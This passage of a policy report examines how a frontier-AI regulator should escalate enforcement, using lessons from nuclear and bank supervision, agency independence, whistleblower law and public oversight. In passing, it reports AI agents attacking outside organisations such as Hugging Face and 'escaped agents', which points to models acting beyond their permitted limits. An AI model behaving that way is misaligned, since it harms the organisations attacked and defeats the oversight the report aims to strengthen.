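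GAO criticised the standard of proof that NRC officials applied. They believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breaking the leakage rule, but they could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. They had no guidance for such decisions, so they used the rules for amending a licence. Their risk estimate multiplied a 1 in 50 chance each year that a tube would fail by a 1 in 370 chance that the failure would damage the reactor core. This gave a risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year, which was above the level the agency normally accepted, and the estimate left out corrosion. The NRC had also classed FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

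The NRC's inspector general went further and concluded that officials had delayed the shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, called most of the inspector general's findings unjustified. He said that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in a short delay, that the cracks turned out to be as small as the staff had predicted, and that nobody knew about the corrosion at the time. He conceded that staff should have documented their reasons earlier. GAO found no records that could settle what the officials' motive was.

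Meserve was right about the cracks. But an inspection can also reveal dangers nobody has predicted, which is a reason not to postpone it. The corrosion was also at least partly foreseeable, since French plants had already found that leaking coolant could corrode a reactor lid. Even afterwards, the NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance for shutdown decisions.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

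On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and state officials closed it the next day. At the time, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings (formal demands to correct a weakness), about three times as many as similar banks.

A review by the Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, blamed four things:

- the bank's directors and managers, who failed to manage its risks;
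- supervisors who did not appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew;
- supervisors who did not make it fix known problems quickly enough;
- weaker rules and a less assertive approach to supervision after Congress changed the law in 2018.

Supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, while repeatedly noting that it managed risk poorly. They first downgraded the bank in August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to correct problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

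Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021, staff warned the bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it.

Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that examiners had enough tools but spent their time on management processes rather than core financial risks. The 31 findings partly support this. About a dozen concerned computer systems and data security, six concerned the bank's access to ready cash, and only one concerned interest rates, although rising rates had caused the losses that alarmed depositors. Tougher enforcement of all 31 would have improved the bank's data security as well as its finances. Still, the six findings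 on ready cash dated from November 2021, so supervisors had 16 months to act on a weakness that mattered.

The Federal Reserve told examiners to consider the number of open findings when deciding whether to take stronger action, but its procedures set no threshold. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommended measurable criteria. Federal Reserve officials answered that fixed criteria could limit examiners' judgment when new risks appear. That worry is reasonable, because a trigger works only if it measures the right thing. Banking law requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls, but supervisors still rated Silicon Valley Bank's capital satisfactory in its last full assessment. Another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted a good compromise in 2023. If a bank has not corrected a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider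 stronger action and must explain in writing if they decide against it.

### Persuasion first, with a credible threat

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of when a regulator should become tougher. It arranges the regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists and moves back down if it reforms.

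The argument draws on game theory. A regulator and a company deal with each other many times, so the regulator does best by cooperating first, punishing evasion and forgiving a company that changes its behaviour. Persuasion takes few resources and keeps information flowing, but it works on reluctant companies only if they expect harsher measures to follow. The regulator therefore needs a severe sanction that it rarely uses but is willing to use.

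At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors issued 54 findings from 2019 onwards but never finished escalating beyond them, so the bank had little reason to fear another finding. The NRC did threaten a severe sanction, a shutdown order, and the threat brought FirstEnergy's shutdown forward by six weeks. But the NRC dropped the order in exchange for measures it had not properly analysed.

The pyramid has weaknesses that matter for AI. A regulator can escalate only if it notices that a company is resisting, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. A sanction can also be too drastic to be believable. Few companies would expect a regulator to withdraw a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users over a late report, so the regulator needs intermediate steps, such as limiting how many agents a developer may run. In an emergency, such as an agent attacking a hospital, officials should be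 able to use emergency powers immediately instead of starting with the mildest measures.

### How the AI Office is using its powers

The AI Office has chosen to start with technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". The office expected to intensify them after it gained its formal powers in August 2026.

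There is a good case for a regulator to work informally with developers before it issues orders. Developers understand their models better than officials do, and their engineers will explain more in a technical meeting than their lawyers will in a formal reply. Testing methods are also immature, so an early order might require the wrong safeguard. The European Commission's enforcement of its law on large online platforms gives some support too. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and fined nobody in the first year, yet platforms began to take the law more seriously. But the fine against X came in December 2025, two years after the proceedings opened, and an AI developer might replace its main model a dozen times in that period.

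Critics want the office to show that it will escalate. Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, one of the organisers, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares, 2026). The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November, including The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also asked, in Uuk's summary, for the full range of escalating measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

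The office has escalated, but only as far as formal questions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was time for the companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models, its strongest measure. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

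A threat becomes less believable each time officials repeat it without acting, so the office should publish its triggers for moving from one step to the next. The triggers below are suggestions, not EU policy.

| Current step | Trigger for the next step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | No full answer within 30 days | Formal information request |
| Information request | Logs or a victim's records contradict the answer | Evaluation of the model |
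| Evaluation | Testers defeat a safeguard that the developer relied on | Request to repair it by a set date |
| Request to repair | The developer misses the date without a good reason | Fine, or restriction of the model |
| Restriction | The danger remains | Withdrawal or recall |

Officials could depart from the triggers if they gave written reasons. Without such a rule, the office could repeatedly delay action to gather more evidence, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors did.

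The office should also be careful about rewarding cooperation with less scrutiny. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign the Code of Practice receive more trust, while others can expect more questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and models from both attacked outside organisations in 2026. Similarly, the NRC inspected FirstEnergy less because it had a good opinion of the company, during the years when its reactor's lid was probably corroding.

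### Separating safety from promotion

An agency that must both promote an industry and police it has a reason to overlook bad news. Several governments have responded by splitting such agencies, usually after a scandal or an accident.

The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power from 1954. Critics accused it of neglecting safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it, giving its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research to another agency. The Minerals Management Service sold offshore drilling leases, collected billions of dollars in royalties and enforced safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the Interior Department divided those jobs among three bodies.

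Japan's nuclear regulator used to belong to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator. In 2012 Japan created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear energy. The new authority has been willing to refuse applications, and in 2024 it rejected one to restart a reactor because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

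Separating regulation from promotion helps, but it has limits. The NRC had been independent of nuclear promotion for 27 years when it let the Davis-Besse plant keep running. Reorganisation can also take years of effort. In 2016 Congress's audit office found that restructuring at the new offshore safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

Both main candidates for regulating frontier AI would also have a role in promoting the industry. The FRONTIER Act would give its powers to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. The EU's AI Office has teams that support AI research and industry as well as teams that enforce the law, and it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade. Soares reports that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big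 price". Officials considering a large fine for OpenAI would know that it might lead to tariffs on European cars.

A new agency could concentrate on safety and recruit specialists, but it would need time to hire people, write procedures and win its first court cases. An existing agency has lawyers and investigators from the first day, but AI may have to compete with its older work. New York chose a middle course by creating a new office inside its financial regulator. This is probably the best model when a law must take effect soon, provided the office has its own budget and the host agency does not also promote AI.

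### Staff and pay

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) lists 36 people in the evaluation unit. The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

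The AI Office has fewer than 40 safety staff to cover all the frontier developers that sell in Europe. By comparison, the Federal Reserve expanded its team for Silicon Valley Bank alone from about eight people to 20 in 2021. The new team still needed considerable time to make its first assessments, even though supervisors had studied the banking industry for generations.

Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, which makes it a stronger testing body than the AI Office's safety team. However, it tests models by agreement with developers and cannot fine them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also depends on developers' cooperation. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so no federal agency has staff to enforce one.

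Pay is a large part of the problem. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, and an experienced researcher can earn several times that at a frontier developer. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let the government pay technical experts more than the scale allows, but the July bill dropped this provision. Several US financial regulators already have their own pay scales, so Congress has a precedent. Higher pay will not match what the companies offer, but it would help recruit people who want to do public work and cannot afford to at current salaries.

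### Funding by levy or by budget

A legislature that funds a regulator from general taxation can weaken it by cutting its budget, and companies may find it easier to lobby for those cuts than for a weaker law. A levy on the industry is a steadier source of funding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs this way, and industry fees let the FDA hire enough reviewers to shorten its review delays.

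A levy can make the regulator dependent on its largest payers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American savings banks funded the Office of Thrift Supervision through fees, and a bank could leave for another regulator by changing its type of charter. One bank, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. The office was slow to act against Washington Mutual's risky mortgages, and in 2008 the bank became the largest to fail in American history. Congress abolished the office two years later. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so each might pay a fifth of an AI regulator's budget. The levy must therefore be compulsory, and developers must not be able to choose their regulator.

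The amount a levy raises also depends on whether it is based on profit or revenue. The EU's platform law caps its yearly supervisory fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, or profit. AI developers often lose money, so many would pay nothing under that formula. The same percentage of revenue would raise $25 million a year from Elm, the invented developer with $50 billion in revenue, enough to employ 100 specialists at $250,000 each.

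### Moving between regulator and industry

An official who hopes for a job at a company may treat it gently. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. The evidence is mixed. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

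The prospect of a private-sector job may affect officials differently depending on what the future employer wants. Law firms value people who were formidable opponents, whereas a patent applicant values a friendly examiner. An AI evaluator who hopes to work for the developer under review looks more like the patent examiner. It is therefore sensible to bar officials for a year or two from joining a company they have recently supervised, and federal law already imposes a one-year ban on senior bank examiners. A lifetime ban on working in AI would drive away most qualified people.

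Companies can also pressure officials without offering them jobs. Democratic senators have asked Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, about reports that she may have pressed or removed examiners after bank executives complained (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*). These are still allegations, but examiners who believe them may decide that a difficult finding is not worth the risk to their careers.

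Even the review of a failure can be disputed. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* announces a new study of Silicon Valley Bank by an outside firm, Starling. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators object that Starling has connections to Randal Quarles, the architect of the 2019 loosening of bank rules. An AI law should specify, before any accident, who will investigate the regulator, so that officials will find it harder to choose a sympathetic reviewer afterwards.

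### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For 91 years Congress could protect the heads of independent agencies by allowing the president to dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving such a reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld this protection.

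The president can now remove the heads of most independent regulators at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve separately the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that Congress may not protect members of multi-member agencies from dismissal if those agencies exercise executive power. The AI Safety Board in the Schatz-Warner bill would almost certainly fall under this rule if it could enforce the law.

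Supporters of the ruling argue that voters should be able to hold the president responsible for what regulators do. This is a serious argument, because an agency whose leaders nobody can dismiss may ignore the public. But a president who receives support from an AI company, or is angry with one, could now replace an official who refuses to comply. The FRONTIER Act would offer even less protection against this than usual, since the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, without a Senate vote.

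Congress can still slow interference and make it visible. It could require Senate confirmation, set deadlines for decisions, and make the agency head publish reasons for overruling a written safety recommendation from career staff. It could also leave some powers with officials the president cannot dismiss, which in practice means state officials.

### Who should hold the powers, Washington or the states

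The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considers too burdensome, and agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with such laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and New York and Illinois later completed their AI laws.

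The original FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, new state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. Representative Trahan's November revisions would tighten the federal reporting duties. States give up less if the federal rule covers near misses and incidents that a company should have noticed.

The best argument for one national rule is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Fifty sets of audits would take up the time of a small number of experts without making the model much safer. Federal officials can also use classified information about foreign hackers and negotiate with other countries, which a state emergency office cannot do. Aviation safety works this way, and few people would want each state to certify aircraft separately.

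The case for stricter state rules rests mainly on experience. States passed binding laws while Congress debated, and California sued OpenAI when no federal agency had done so. California's regulator also helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on car pollution. Banking provides a warning about early preemption. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from most state laws against predatory lending. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019) found that these banks then made more loans with risky features in the states whose laws no longer bound them.

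*Trump v. Slaughter* strengthens the states' case. If one federal official holds all the powers and the president can dismiss that official, a single White House decision could end enforcement nationwide. A state attorney general answers to different voters. But most states have few people who could assess a frontier model, and California's own emergency office concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not require a report.

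A federal law could keep most of the advantages of both federal and state regulation. It could set one technical standard, let state attorneys general enforce it without federal permission, and override state duties only while the federal rules are in force and the agency has the staff to apply them. If a future administration stopped enforcing the federal rules, the state duties would return.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors may have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their win should strengthen members who want a higher federal standard in return for preemption, although Trump could still veto the resulting bill.

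## Giving the public and its representatives a way to force action

A regulator with staff, money and legal powers can still choose to do nothing. Public-interest oversight lets people outside both the company and the regulator respond when that happens. A law provides this oversight if it lets them obtain information, start an inquiry or challenge a refusal to act. These mechanisms differ mainly in what they can compel.

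| What an outsider can compel | Example | What the authority or company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a hearing for advice | EU Advisory Forum | Ignore the advice |
| A reasoned reply | Petition to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refuse, with reasons |
| Disclosure | Request for official documents | Withhold exempt material |
| A court order | Lawsuit by citizens against a polluter | Appeal |

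### Complaints, alerts and advice in the EU

The European Commission has opened three channels for complaints about AI, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anyone can report a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's exclusive authority. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain that the model's provider has neglected its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. People who work with a provider can report breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

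None of these channels obliges the AI Office to investigate. EU competition law is stronger, because a complainant with a legitimate interest is entitled to reasons if the complaint is rejected and can challenge the rejection in court. Someone whose AI complaint goes unanswered can turn to the European Ombudsman, who examines poor administration but can only make recommendations. Complaints about high-risk systems mostly go to national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point.

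An alert from the Scientific Panel is more likely to lead to action. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Office may then use its formal powers but does not have to.

The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, but it must first suspect a problem. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The Office could help by sending the panel every serious complaint and whistleblower report, with names removed.

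The Advisory Forum is a group of companies, civil society groups and researchers that advises the Commission and member states. Uuk reports that at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, and discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. The forum gives campaigners regular contact with officials but cannot require those officials to respond.

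Outsiders have more power when they request EU documents, because they can challenge a refusal in court. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give the *New York Times* text messages between the Commission president and the head of Pfizer, three years after the newspaper's journalist asked for them. Requests for AI developers' replies to the AI Office would probably meet objections based on trade secrets and continuing investigations.

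### Whistleblower protection in California and Congress

Complaints from the public usually depend on published information, whereas employees can see what a company has left out. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Californian law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, such as an unreported incident or a false statement about the company's safety framework. Only "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

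That danger must also come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. A safety engineer who foresees 40 deaths has no protection under this rule, because the definition requires more than 50 casualties. Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the board.

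Critics say these rules leave out too many people. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, although developers often hire contractors to test models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law also excludes many other jobs and circumstances. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, recommended legal protection for outside evaluators as well as whistleblowers, but SB 53 gives evaluators no such protection.

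The penalties are also weak. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, one hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. Employees can also sue, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. It is less clear whether they can win damages. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections For Employees In The AI Sector* lists damages among the remedies, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the statute for lacking compensatory damages.

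The newsletter post *More on SB 53* objects that the whistleblower provisions have serious side effects and that California already had significant general protections. The existing law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but a developer can put people at risk without breaking any rule, and employees who report that kind of danger are not protected.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, an omission ARI objected to in July. A separate Senate bill, Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and unlike SB 53 it has no casualty threshold. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

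Companies can also use money to keep employees from criticising them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which a less prominent employee could not count on.

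### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October the company publicly accused them of a "breach of trust". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says that an investigation found they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

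The researchers reject that account. Korbak reports being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak says that talking to METR was the job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

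OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. People use disappearing messages to protect sensitive information as well as to hide misconduct, so the setting is consistent with either account. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure (cited in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). If so, the company had a legitimate security interest in controlling it.

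Even if the researchers' account is entirely correct, the main American laws would probably not have protected them:

| Law or bill | What a person may report | To whom | Covers a private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, covered employees | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authority, managers, some colleagues | No |
| California's general law | Any breach of law | Government, managers, some colleagues | No |
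| New York's general law | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Public bodies, supervisors | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Government, Congress, managers | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | A breach of EU law | The company, authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Probably not |

The EU directive can protect someone who goes public because of an imminent danger or because the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. A private message to an evaluator is not a public disclosure, so an employee might have more protection for telling a newspaper than for privately asking an expert. A researcher employed in San Francisco would struggle to rely on European law in either case.

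Nolan quotes a post in which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says that no law he knows of protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and that probably none should. A general right to share company secrets with any private organisation would be hard to limit. But a narrower rule could protect employees who answer questions from an evaluator hired by their company or licensed by the government, provided they follow agreed procedures for model weights and security details. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers access to staff, but staff who fear dismissal have good reason to say little.

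On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring, and that the executives replied that tests had to move quickly so models could ship on time.

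OpenAI could lawfully ignore the letter because individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer. Committees have that power through subpoenas, and Democrats will control the committees from January 2027.

### Paying people who report violations

A successful retaliation claim may restore an employee's job or pay, but it does little for someone who can no longer find work in a small industry. US securities law also rewards whistleblowers. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

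The programme also generates a lot of work. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than half of them from two people. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff would need a quick way to filter reports.

Rewards based on SB 53's penalties would be too small to matter much. 30% of the maximum penalty would be $300,000, far less than the value of the equity Kokotajlo risked. The EU's AI Act doesn't provide for rewards, but 10% of its maximum fine for Elm, the large fictional developer, would be $150 million. If legislators added rewards to the Act, they should probably cap them, since a payment that large might tempt an employee to let a violation grow before reporting it.

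### Lawsuits by citizens

American environmental law lets members of the public enforce some rules. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a person affected by pollution can sue the polluter, or sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to perform a duty that the Act makes mandatory. The plaintiff must normally give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court. Penalties go to the Treasury, but the court can order the losing side to pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

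These suits can succeed against large companies, but they can take more than a decade. In 2010 two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil under the similar Clean Air Act over illegal emissions from its complex in Baytown, Texas. A federal appeals court upheld a $14.25 million penalty in December 2024.

A similar clause in a federal AI law would face a constitutional limit, because plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own. Someone who lives beside a refinery can describe the smell and smoke, but few people could show that a skipped safety test had injured them unless an accident followed.

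Duties to publish information may be easier to enforce. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information they said election law required a political group to disclose. Congress could therefore let citizens sue when a developer fails to publish its safety framework, and give organisations attacked by an AI agent a broader right to sue.

Private plaintiffs cannot seek SB 53's penalties. They can ask for an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, but only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to respond to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided the spending is not only on the lawsuit. This ruling may help the nonprofits that sued OpenAI and four other developers in November.

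### Petitions to the nuclear regulator

Anyone can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suspend a nuclear plant's licence or take other enforcement action. If the petition meets the agency's criteria, staff review it and issue a written decision explaining their reasons, but the agency rarely takes the action requested. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency had not issued an order in response to any of the 38 petitions it received in the 2013 to 2016 financial years.

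That figure suggests that a right to a reply gives petitioners little influence if the agency alone judges whether the reply is good enough. It does not show that the NRC ignored 38 real dangers, since some petitions may have been weak or may have led to smaller changes. Courts seldom help petitioners, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

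Congress can overcome that presumption by limiting the agency's discretion. An AI law could require the regulator to answer a documented petition within 60 days and to open an inquiry if the petition shows that a developer failed to meet a specific duty. It could also let the petitioner sue to enforce both requirements. Officials would still decide what penalty to seek. The court would only have to decide whether they had answered and investigated, which judges can do without expertise in AI.

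### A public advocate for AI

Most American states pay a consumer advocate to represent households when an electricity or gas company asks to raise its prices. The company has accountants, engineers and lawyers, but each customer has only a few dollars a month at stake and so has little reason to hire any. The advocate's staff can examine the company's figures, question its witnesses and appeal the regulator's decision.

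Florida's record suggests that this can work. Littlechild (2009) found that settlements involving the state's advocate accounted for more than three quarters of the value of utility rate reductions between 1976 and 2002. Some of those reductions might have happened anyway, but the advocate was a serious negotiator. California reimburses independent groups for their costs if they make a substantial contribution to a utility case.

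An AI advocate could have access to confidential incident reports and audits, under a duty of secrecy, and a right to challenge the regulator in court. That access would address the main weakness of a public petition, that the petitioner has not seen the evidence. A levy on developers could pay for the advocate's office. The government should not be able to dismiss the advocate for bringing an unwelcome case, although since *Trump v. Slaughter* that protection would be easier to provide at the state level than the federal level.

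### The Midas Project's complaint

Outside groups with no official role already check whether AI companies keep their promises. On 14 September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. It had compared what OpenAI promised with what the company published.

In May, OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. The company said it would assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

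OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment for loss of control, so it cannot fully replace the newer one. The complaint looks strong on the published record, unless OpenAI assigned the tiers privately and the framework did not commit it to publishing them.

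The Midas Project cannot force OpenAI to produce its internal assessments or force the Attorney General to respond to its complaint. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per model. The complaint still gave the state a specific claim to investigate at almost no public cost. The group could make that claim only because the law required OpenAI to publish a framework.

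### Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation

Two leading developers have bodies in their corporate structures that are supposed to protect the public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove most of the company's directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes the trust as independent and designed to keep trustees free of financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors.

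Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and completed the sale in November. Under the filing, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The founders can elect three directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a further check on the trust, in which a board committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats, or the trust's removal of that director without cause, and send the decision to a vote of employees.

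The trust can therefore replace directors who neglect safety, but it cannot order the company to withdraw a model. The public cannot make the trust act either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

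The trust's power has no end date, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that amendments could change it. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust agreement was not public in early October, so outsiders could not check exactly whose consent an amendment required.

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger ties to public officials. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes how former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional business. The two officials let a revised plan proceed that October in return for written commitments. The nonprofit Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business, OpenAI Group. The Foundation's safety committee can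 require safeguards and halt a model's release. On safety questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

OpenAI must notify the attorneys general of significant changes to this arrangement, and they can go to court if they think the Foundation is betraying its charitable purpose. Members of the public generally cannot bring such a case. The Foundation is also not fully independent of the business, because nearly all of its directors also sat on the business's board when the new structure began. California has since sued both the Foundation and the business over the escaped agents, so the state evidently does not regard the Foundation's supervision as a substitute for its own.

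Both bodies can act faster than a regulator and see information that outsiders cannot, but neither has to explain publicly why it did nothing. A law could require such bodies to publish their governing agreements and to report each year on the safety disputes they considered, with security details removed.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen largely by lottery who hear evidence, discuss a public question and make recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed.

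In France, an assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to put them forward "without filter", but the government rejected some and weakened others, and the members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Belgium's German-speaking community has a more reliable procedure. Its parliament must discuss an assembly's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any.

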